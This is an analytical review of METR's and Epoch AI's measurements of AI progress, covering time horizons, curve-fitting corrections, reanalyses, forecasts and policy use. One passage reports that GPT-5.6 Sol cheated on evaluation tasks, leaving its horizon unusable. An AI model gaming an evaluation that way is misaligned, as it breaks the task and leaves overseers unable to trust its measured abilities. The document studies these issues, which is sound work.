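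Epoch AI added a dataset on AI chip sales in January 2026. Sales figures don't show where every chip ends up, so it has also studied smuggling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 report that estimates how much smuggled computing power had reached China. The top of the estimated range was more than five times the bottom, as one might expect given that smugglers try to hide their trade.

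Epoch tracks chip rental prices to convert amounts of compute into dollar costs. In its study of OpenAI's spending, it assumed that renting an Nvidia H100 cost $1.50 to $3 an hour, with a general market price of about $2. Epoch also tracks the cost of using a model of a given capability, which it said in January 2026 was falling rapidly.

Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually trail the best closed ones. The gap can be measured as the time since a closed model first reached the same ECI score. In Epoch's September 2026 data, the open model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 157.3 points. It came out on 16 July 2026, a little over four months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to pass that level. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points, so the lag could be between just under three months and seven months.

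### What public data leave out

Epoch AI's training compute figures cover only the final training run, so they can mislead readers about how much a developer is investing in research. For example, a chart of final training runs would show compute falling from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, but *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, because OpenAI ran more experiments. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

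Epoch AI bases its counts of large models on publicly announced ones, which it describes as a subset of all AI models. The counts can therefore miss models that companies train but never announce. Researchers can use satellite images of data centers to estimate the most training a company could be doing, but the images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In January 2026, Epoch AI was still seeking money to extend its satellite tracking of the largest data centers to China.

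The ECI likewise leaves out models that only their developers can use. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 suggests that this can affect estimates of progress. According to Globaia, METR measured how much Anthropic's progress had sped up on the company's own version of the ECI and got a higher figure than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's version isn't directly comparable with Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version gives more weight to programming and work by agents, and that mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the top end.

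Public data reveal even less about how developers use their models internally. Epoch's benchmark scores and satellite images can't show how much of a developer's research its AI is already doing. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR obtained nonpublic information about internal use from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

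## Can outsiders check the figures?

METR and Epoch AI release enough data for outsiders to recompute many of their figures, but they keep most of their test tasks secret. Several people have reanalyzed METR's data with other methods. Their results cast little doubt on the growth trend in time horizons, but more on the estimates for individual models.

METR's time-horizon page links to its analysis code and raw data. Each row of the data covers one attempt by a model and lists the task, the result and how long the task takes people. Anyone who can run a regression can redraw the chart or fit a different curve. For TH1.1, METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, so other evaluators can use the same software on their own tasks.

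Epoch AI publishes databases of models and hardware, benchmark scores, and data on individual data centers. A reader who thinks Epoch assumed the wrong utilization for GPT-4's chips can substitute another figure and redo the calculation. This only checks the arithmetic, since outsiders still don't know how many chips OpenAI used. Even so, readers can do far more with these figures than with METR's report on Anthropic. Rodriguez says METR admits that the report's redactions make readers rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

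Among the main papers, METR's time-horizon paper has the clearest record of peer review. It appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference where other researchers review submissions. The conference version added the word "Software" to the title, making it "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks", which describes the evidence better. METR published its later task sets and its second productivity trial as posts on its own website. Peer review has limits, and METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting about five months after the conference version appeared.

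### Secret tasks

METR publishes only some of its tasks as examples, to keep the rest out of training data. To test an open model, it also has to find a hosting company that won't keep the text of its private tasks. Epoch made public two of the 50 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier and set aside 20 of the others as a private holdout. If a model did much better on the rest than on the holdout, Epoch would have reason to suspect contamination.

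Outsiders can't look for faults in tasks that METR keeps secret. When METR put together TH1.1, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or that were easy to cheat on. Marcus and Davis praised the quality of METR's tasks, but they were judging by the examples METR had chosen to publish.

Secrecy doesn't fully protect the test either. In late 2025, shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the best models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems and raise its horizon without seeing the tasks, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that METR's conclusion also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other datasets. This is a reasonable defense of the trend, but it does little to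 support the score of a particular new model.

### What "ten times longer" means

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of pieces that join smoothly. They fitted the same curve to all the models and did not let it go down as tasks got longer.

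The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means METR's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than its three-minute ones. A model that completes half of the three-minute tasks should complete nearly half of the 30-minute tasks too, so a small improvement can move its horizon from three minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase but requires a much larger improvement.

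On METR's chart, the steps from three minutes to 30 and from 30 minutes to five hours have the same height because each is a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that difficulty rises by a tenth of a point per doubling inside the flat region and by one point outside it. The model would then need to improve by about 0.33 points for the first step and about 3.3 points for the second.

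A tenfold increase in horizon within this region is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has improved. The problem mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era. For some with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so a rise from one hour to ten is less suspect. But the data end at tasks of about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between difficulty and human time should stay nearly straight beyond that. They recommend publishing plots of this relationship alongside the horizons, which would be especially useful for a set with longer tasks, such as TH2.

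A flexible curve can fit chance patterns in the data, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks it had not been fitted to. They divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four, predicted the results for the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. They compared two versions of their method with a variant of METR's formula that uses the same slope for all models. Both versions did better on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual models the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

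One version also accounted for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. If attempts were independent, as the simpler formula assumes, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. They did so 83% of the time. Running a model eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, the rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (*R*² of 0.996). METR's chart may therefore show models' relative ability on these tasks more reliably than the length of task they can do.

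Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. One degree Celsius, by contrast, is always the same increase in temperature. The objection would also apply to Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale, but their finding about short tasks doesn't depend on the scale. If models succeed about equally often at three-minute and 30-minute tasks, those tasks are about equally hard for them on any scale.

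### Other results from the same data

ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons without treating the human times as exact, and also tried counting people's failed attempts. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The horizons were less stable:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
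| Make all human times wrong by as much as people typically differ | Horizons up to 2.3 times as long or as short |

An error of the last kind could change a four-hour horizon to about 1.7 or 9.2 hours. ErnestScribbler published the code, nearly all of it written by an AI, and asked METR for the data needed to check whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people.

A different definition can change the trend as well. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's baseliners. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so a model can match them on those tasks with lower reliability. But METR's baseliners sometimes gave up on tasks they could have finished, which makes them a doubtful standard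 of human reliability.

The 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, has attracted particular criticism. METR says a more flexible curve would be better, but it hadn't used one partly because the 80% figure was "kind of an afterthought" and partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand.

Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. In his view, they apply to a task of typical difficulty for its length and don't account for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of typical difficulty. If it has a 97% chance on the easier half of one-hour tasks and a 35% chance on the harder half, its average success rate is only 66%. It would average 80% only on shorter tasks.

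The reasoning is sound, but a factor of ten seems too large. METR fits its curve to results from easy and hard tasks together, so the curve should already reflect much of this variation. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly modeled differences in difficulty, and their curves for the strongest models were still close to those from the simpler formula. Moss himself calculates that the correction would change forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers all the horizons without changing their growth much.

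The UK AI Security Institute has also fitted its own trend line to METR's 80% horizons. Such a fit can show whether METR calculated the doubling time sensibly, but not whether the horizons are right.

### The productivity data

METR's second productivity trial lost many of the tasks and people that might have gained most from AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to look for differences among the remaining tasks and people. A regression like METR's on the whole sample gave an average time saving of 6%.

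TFD then divided the tasks by the forecasts programmers had made before the coin flip. The saving was 12% on tasks where they expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD had first tried using the difference between the forecasts directly, got odd results, and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger contrast. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence than if TFD had fixed the cutoff in advance.

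To compare programmers, TFD used a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average effect and each person's deviation from it. In this model, the average saving was 7%, and the programmer who gained most saved 25%. TFD did not estimate the uncertainty of these figures.

TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing data, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the programmers were missing:

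1. Add the seven-point gap between the two kinds of task to the overall 6%, then average the result with the original 6%. This gives about 9.5%.
2. Do the same with the top programmer's 25%, which gives about 28.5%.
3. Average the two results, which gives about 19%. TFD reports 20%, presumably from unrounded figures.

This calculation assumes that all the missing programmers would gain as much as the one who gained most in the trial. TFD chose values to produce a large effect and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. The exercise shows that METR's explanation could account for a substantial gap between the measured saving and the true one, but it can't show that the explanation is correct, because the data don't include the tasks needed to test this.

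### New measurements and outside tests

All these analyses start from METR's own measurements. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, better statistics won't reveal it. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the measurement with new tasks or check whether the figures predict something outside the test.

METR has repeated the time-horizon measurement itself, with TH1.1, TH2 and tests in other fields. Supporters cite similar trends on other benchmarks as confirmation. In a discussion at Transformer, an AI news site, Witkin objected that those benchmarks share METR's problems. He said that annotators guessed many of the human completion times, that the tasks are unrealistic, and that developers train their models for all of these benchmarks. His objection is strongest against the claim that each benchmark is an independent confirmation.

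Tests on new tasks have also shown limits to the method. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. Where human time hardly predicts success, even a carefully calculated time horizon has little meaning.

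Developers' records of real work provide the most direct outside test of the chart so far. OpenAI's agents completed far fewer of the tasks its researchers gave them than one would expect from METR's curve, although the two sets of hours aren't directly comparable. The evidence for METR's and Epoch's other figures is less complete.

| Output | Recomputation | New measurement | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
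| Time horizons | Several, including by Nguyen and Fithian and ErnestScribbler | TH1.1, TH2 and other fields, by METR | Developers' records, with much lower success rates |
| Productivity trials | Second trial, by TFD | Second trial, with serious selection effects | None known |
| Epoch's training compute | Possible from public inputs and formulas | Estimates from benchmark scores when other data are missing | Score-based estimates against known figures, off by a factor of 2.2 on average |
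| Epoch Capabilities Index | Comparison of different trend curves, by Epoch | Regular addition of models and benchmarks, by Epoch | Close correlation with METR's time horizons |

The correlation in the last row is weaker support than it appears, because any two measures that rise rapidly over the same years will correlate. Epoch ran a more demanding test by trying AI models on its own staff's work, and the models with the highest index scores didn't pass.

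## How have the published trends and projections held up?

METR and Epoch AI have both revised important figures, some of them more than once. A revision doesn't necessarily mean that the old figure was a mistake, because figures change in four ways:

- Correction of an error: the evaluator made a mistake, for example in the code that fits a curve, so the old figure was wrong from the start.
- Re-estimation: the evaluator has better data or better tasks and measures the same thing again.
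- A change in the world: the old figure was right for its period, but AI has since started to improve faster or slower.
- A failed forecast: the evaluator projected a value for some date, and the real value turned out to be different.

METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI models can complete has fallen from about seven months to about 3.6 months, partly because METR changed its tasks but mostly because newer models improved faster.

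### METR's doubling time

| Date | Event | Figures | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First paper | Doubling every 212 days since 2019 | Original estimate |
| 29 January 2026 | TH1.1 replaces TH1 | Doubling time since 2023 falls from 165 to 131 days; since 2024, from 109 to 89 | Re-estimation |
| 3 March 2026 | METR fixes its curve fitting | Recent models' horizons fall by up to 20% | Correction |
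| 8 May 2026 | METR adds a warning to its chart | Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable | None; the tasks are too short |
| 26 June 2026 | METR reports on GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours | None; no usable estimate |
| 20 November 2026 | First results from TH2 | Doubling about every 3.6 months | Re-estimation and a change in the world |

The average doubling time since 2019 has hardly changed, so the original finding has held up well as a description of those years. By January 2026, METR had added the 2025 models and got a doubling time of 196 days on its original tasks, with an interval from 162 to 223. It got the same result when it used TH1.1 for the newer models and kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it didn't retest.

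The figures for shorter periods changed more. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks (eight hours or more) in the new set, compared with six of 14 in the old one. The new set therefore tests strong models on more long tasks but relies more on estimates of how long those tasks take.

On the old tasks, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, about 54 times as long. On the new tasks, their horizons were 3.5 and 320 minutes, a 91-fold difference. Neither model had changed, so the shorter doubling time in January reflected METR's revised estimate of progress over the previous three years, not new progress in 2026.

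METR moved its tests to different software at the same time. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of these changes were due to chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did score significantly better with the old software. METR attributes most of the revision to the tasks and to chance. On the new tasks, each of the three models it ran with both systems had a very similar horizon with each.

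Part of the apparent speed-up since 2023 may also come from measuring difficulty in minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 and o1, so modest improvements in 2023 and 2024 could have produced large gains in time horizon.

### The mistake in the curve fitting

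METR meant to choose the horizon and slope that made each model's results as probable as possible. Until March 2026, however, its code maximized

10 × *L* − *β*²

where *L* is the weighted sum of log probabilities that METR wanted to maximize, and *β* is the slope of the curve. Subtracting *β*² makes the fit prefer a gentler slope. Statisticians often add a penalty like this on purpose, to stop a curve from following chance patterns, and call it regularization. In this case, METR concedes that there was no good reason to pull the slopes toward zero.

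A gentler slope lengthens the horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model completes 77% of four-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, its success rate falls to 50% after two doublings, at 16 hours. With a slope of 0.5, it takes 2.4 doublings, and the horizon is about 21 hours. For a weak model that completes only 23% of four-minute tasks, the 50% point is at a shorter task length, and the same change in slope shortens the horizon from 60 seconds to about 45.

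The mistake therefore made progress look slightly faster than it was. It also affected the doubling times METR had published in January. If the correction lowered only the newest models' estimates, and by the full 20%, it would remove about a third of a doubling from the six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, making the doubling time since 2023 about 5% longer.

The effect on single models was larger. In an interview with Lee, METR's Joel Becker recalled a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The corrected figure is 11 hours and 59 minutes, 17% less. Becker thought that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours, so the mistake mattered less than the choice of tasks.

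### Models beyond the range of the tasks

METR's progress report for February 2026 (METR 2026) already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated. In May, 14 weeks after announcing the new set, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. It added no more models until at least August.

The next attempt failed because of cheating. In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same runs:

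| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as METR normally does | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval is almost six years of full-time work. When the runs with cheating were left out, several of the long tasks had no data, so almost nothing limited how high the estimate could go. Counting those runs as failures gives a more plausible number, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

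METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly because of the long-term trend in capabilities. That was a sensible way to judge the risk, but Sol can't also serve as evidence for the trend, because METR had already used the trend to interpret Sol.

### Scoring the seven-month trend

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour when Anthropic released it in February 2025. METR's doubling times give these projections for later models:

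| Doubling time | February 2026 | About September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days (2025 paper) | 3.3 hours | 6 hours |
| 131 days (TH1.1, since 2023) | 6.9 hours | 18 hours |
| 89 days (TH1.1, since 2024) | 17 hours | 71 hours |
| Measured | About 12 hours | About 40 hours |

The February 2026 value was measured on Opus 4.6 and has an interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. The September value is the work week that Faisal relayed for GPT-6 Astra. It has no published interval and comes from a different set of tasks.

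A seven-month doubling time was too slow. It projects 3.3 hours, which is below the interval for Opus 4.6. Even the fastest rate in the paper's 95% interval, a doubling every 171 days, gives only 4.4 hours. Going from one hour to 12 in a year means doubling every 3.3 months, and the ends of the Opus 4.6 interval correspond to doubling times of about two and five months.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet goes up to 106 minutes, and a seven-month doubling time from there would give 5.8 hours for Opus 4.6, just inside that model's interval. But METR would have to have greatly underestimated the earlier model's horizon and overestimated the later one's, whereas errors in its horizons tend to go in the same direction.

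METR's other analyses of the data don't support the projection either. Its lowest estimate for Opus 4.6, which leaves out public tasks and adjusts for errors in the human times, is 5 hours and 9 minutes. If the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at an hour, that would still mean a doubling about every five months.

Most of this miss reflects faster progress in the models themselves. TH1.1 changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated time horizon by only four minutes, so the new tasks can't explain a twelvefold rise. By January 2026, before METR had measured Opus 4.6 or finished TH1.1, one of the 2025 paper's main authors had written that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months (METR). With a seven-month doubling time, they would have grown by a factor of 2.4 over that period.

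The paper's interval of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time measured how precisely METR knew the average rate from 2019 to early 2025. The bootstrap could not show whether the next year would resemble that average, so the interval gave little protection against a change in the trend. METR had separately mentioned a possible four-month doubling time for models from 2024, which would have put the time horizon at eight hours in February 2026. That projection was better, but it was based on too few models to be the main one.

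An individual result can be consistent with a trend but too imprecise to test it. In November 2025, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 1 hour and 15 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. METR called this an on-trend improvement over GPT-5, which was released three and a half months earlier and had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Over that period, a seven-month doubling time would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours and 15 minutes, and a doubling time of three and a half months would have raised it to about 4 hours and 35 minutes. Both values are well inside the interval.

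### The forecast for month-long tasks

In a 2025 paper, METR extrapolated its trend to about 2030. It predicted that if its results carried over to real software work, AI would by then succeed 50% of the time at many software tasks that take a person a month.

The projection for when AI will complete month-long tasks isn't due yet, but it looks too cautious on METR's own tasks. Going from 40 hours in September 2026 to a working month of 167 hours takes about two doublings. AI would reach that length in spring 2027 at one doubling every 3.6 months, or in late 2027 if growth slowed to one doubling every seven months.

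The forecast could still fail for real work. The rough curve through OpenAI's records of its own research tasks gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 13 minutes in October 2026, 2.6 times as long as seven months earlier. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month in mid-2029. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach a month in mid-2030, slightly later than forecast. A curve based on two groups of tasks is very weak evidence for either date, but it shows that the forecast is much less likely to hold if success means finishing the work researchers actually delegate.

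METR may also have difficulty testing the forecast directly. Lee calculated that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay, if METR could find experienced programmers with that much free time.

Month-long tasks might not be a distinct level of difficulty. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that an hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month's work on an online shop is easier to divide, since one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory system. She suspects that many long projects are collections of shorter tasks. If so, a model that can reliably do two-week tasks might manage much longer projects by giving parts to other agents.

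According to the post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's colleague Tom suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need. Team time and solo time have been similar for METR's tasks so far, but they could diverge as tasks get longer. Solo time might then start growing faster than exponentially without a comparable jump in what AI can do. Cotra doubts that dividing up the work will fully solve the problem, because people on long projects benefit from understanding the whole.

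### What METR's staff expected

Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 is one of the few by METR's current staff that include probabilities, though she made it shortly before announcing that she worked there. She predicted what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The old trend implied a little less than 20 hours, and she raised this to a median of 24 hours in case progress had sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

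By 5 March she thought this was much too low. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour result lies between the two forecasts. It already exceeds Cotra's original median, but is only at the edge of the range to which she gave a 60% chance, which is unremarkable for a forecast of that kind. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and another four months of growth at METR's latest rate would bring the horizon to about 85 hours by the end of the year. The first forecast would then be much too low and the second slightly too high. However, Cotra gave her estimate for tasks like those in TH1.1, and TH2 contains different tasks.

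She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. One outcome can't show whether 10% was right, since a good forecaster's 10% predictions should usually not come true.

METR's investigation of Anthropic also suggested faster progress than its team had expected. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) The team had not expected substantial acceleration. Without a number, that expectation can't be scored properly, but it was evidently too low if METR's estimate is right.

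### Epoch's trends

Epoch has revised its estimates of the inputs to AI as well as its benchmarks.

| Subject | Earlier statement | Later statement |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of training compute | Doubling about every six months (2022) | Four- to fivefold a year (2024) |
| When training text runs out | Before 2026 for high-quality text (2022) | Between 2026 and 2032 (2024) |
| Compute needed for a given capability | Halves about every eight months (2024) | Falls about sixfold a year (2025) |
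| Scaling to 2030 | Training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible (2024) | Bottlenecks likely surmountable (2025) |
| FrontierMath's hardest tier | 50 problems (2025) | 43 problems after corrections (2026) |

The compute trend has been the most stable. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that training compute had doubled about every six months since around 2010, which is about fourfold growth a year. Two years later, Epoch put the growth at four to five times a year. The two estimates aren't completely independent, because the later one included most of the same models.

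Epoch pushed back its projection of when developers would run out of training text. In 2022, *Will We Run Out of Data?*, by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch, projected that developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision estimated that models would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The 2022 paper had counted mainly books, papers and similar material as high quality, but newer research suggested that carefully filtered web pages were just as useful and that models could train on the same text several times.

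The forecast changed because Epoch re-estimated the stock of text, not because the amount of text on the internet had suddenly changed. Epoch withdrew the first forecast before its date arrived, so nobody could score it, but anyone who had planned around the date forecast in 2022 would still have been misled. The new range has only just begun, and it is so wide that nobody will be able to call it wrong for several years unless developers exhaust the stock first.

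Epoch's estimates of algorithmic efficiency, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, also differ. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with an interval of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, with a range of 1.8- to 5.3-fold. The sixfold estimate from 2025 is just above this range. But the earlier work measured how well models predict text, while the later work used benchmark scores and gave a very wide range. The two results therefore don't show whether progress sped up, and neither is precise enough to rule out the other.

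It is too early to judge the projections for 2030. In 2024, Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would be feasible by the end of the decade. If training compute grew four to five times a year from Epoch's figure for Grok-3 in February 2025, it would reach that level between late 2028 and mid-2029. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch report commissioned by Google DeepMind, examined compute, power and data again and found each potential bottleneck likely to be surmountable. A claim that this growth is possible is weaker than a prediction that companies will pay for it.

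Epoch argued that GPT-5 used less training compute than the model before it, but that GPT-6 probably wouldn't. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but the forecast is hard to check without a reliable estimate of that model's training compute.

The faster trend that Epoch dated from April 2024 has continued on the index that Epoch used to find it. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score on its capabilities index was rising by 15.5 points a year. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate gives about 167 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch's September page on the model. The slower rate from before April 2024 would have given 159. Epoch's estimate already included data from part of this period, so this is only a partial test of the trend.

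### The corrected mathematics problems

Epoch's clearest correction is to FrontierMath. In June 2026, it released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. This is a high rate for a benchmark written and reviewed by professional mathematicians. Few people can solve problems at this level, which makes them a good test but also hard to check.

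If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. Such errors make models look worse than they are, and the effect grows as models improve, because a weak model would have failed those problems anyway. Not every error changes a score, so 42% is not the share of results that were wrong. Even so, scores from before and after the update shouldn't appear on one trend line without an adjustment.

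AI's abilities also changed quickly that year. In January 2026, Epoch described the hardest tier as largely unsaturated, since all models together had solved only 17 of its 48 private problems. QbitAI reported that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections alone can't explain a rise of that size. Epoch was already preparing a new benchmark of unsolved problems for when the tier became too easy, so its January description was not a failed forecast.

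### Do the errors lean one way?

Most forecasts of progress on tests have been too low, including METR's seven-month trend, Cotra's January median and the METR team's expectations about Anthropic. Only Cotra's March guess may turn out too high. Epoch's first date for running out of text was too early.

There are too few cases to establish a general bias. Even if the cases were independent and over- and underestimates were equally likely, the three misses from METR would fall on the same side a quarter of the time. The cases aren't independent, though, because all three forecasters were looking at the same field during the same speed-up, so their misses are closer to one piece of evidence than three. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same methods would have produced three overestimates.

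Errors in the level of individual horizons may lean the other way. METR's regularization mistake made the strongest models look too good, and most of the alternative methods it tried for Opus 4.6 also gave lower 50% horizons:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower, at 7 hours and 11 minutes |
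| Adjustment for errors in human times | 25% to 40% lower |

For the last adjustment, METR adds random errors to the human times, records how much the horizon rises, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors at all. The estimate is very uncertain, but there is good reason to expect a lower figure. When task lengths are noisy, the tasks listed as longest include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, so a strong model gets too much credit for completing them.

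Some adjustments lower the horizons, but counting people's failed attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, raised them. The adjustments partly offset one another, and no one has combined all of them in a single estimate.

The projections may have been too high for real work. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the records from OpenAI and Google, though he also says the forecasters were "stunningly accurate" in many cases. The same projection can be too low for METR's tasks and too high for office work. It can be scored fairly only if the forecaster says in advance which tasks count, what success rate is enough and when the forecast falls due. Cotra's January forecast met all three conditions, and most of the others met only one or two.

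## Who uses this research, and what do they take from it?

International advisory bodies, forecasters, investors and journalists quote METR's and Epoch AI's figures, but it is much harder to show that the figures changed anyone's decisions. People also tend to drop the conditions as they repeat the figures, so that an AI model's 50% chance of completing certain software tasks ends up being described as an ability to do people's jobs.

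### Governments and international bodies

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, to give governments a shared summary of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its second edition, use METR's time horizons in several chapters. The press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026) mentions them too. The success rate comes and goes:

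| Passage | Statement | Success rate given |
|---|---|---|
| Key developments | Agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour | None |
| What general-purpose AI is | The complexity of software benchmark tasks that agents can do doubles about every seven months | None |
| Current capabilities | The best systems manage tasks of just over two hours, or of 25 minutes | 50% for two hours, 80% for 25 minutes |
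| Capabilities by 2030 | Half-hour tasks now, several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend continues | 80% |
| Press release | AI can complete some software tasks that take a programmer "multiple hours" | None |

The half hour in the first row is evidently METR's 80% horizon, and the "multiple hours" in the last row must be the 50% horizon. An official who read only the highlights would think AI about five times less capable than one who read only the press release. "Reliably" is also too strong a word for a system that fails one time in five.

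Bengio and colleagues are more careful in the chapters. They warn that many professions would need a success rate above 80% before letting AI work unsupervised, and they add that METR's tasks are cleaner than real software work. They conclude that reliable automation of long or complex tasks is still infeasible.

Their doubling time of seven months was already going out of date when they published on 3 February 2026. Five days earlier, METR had announced a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. Seven months was still about right as an average since 2019, but they used it to project forward. An 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025 would reach about seven hours at the end of 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and about 38 hours if it doubled every 131 days.

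The International AI Safety Report had begun to publish shorter updates between editions because significant changes can occur within months or even weeks (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, presented the first of these updates to readers of Transformer. It cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could complete had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, and it specified that the finding was for 50% reliability and covered only software and related research. METR's finding may have contributed to the decision to publish more often, but it was not the only reason, since the article also cited fast progress in mathematics and science.

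Epoch AI supplied the data for three of the Safety Report's charts, which show benchmark scores, training compute and AI companies' revenue. Bengio and colleagues describe compute as growing fivefold a year. They write in the chapter's summary that it could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, but in the main text that the current trend would lead to roughly 3,000 times as much. These figures differ by a factor of 24 and seem to cover different periods, since fivefold growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five.

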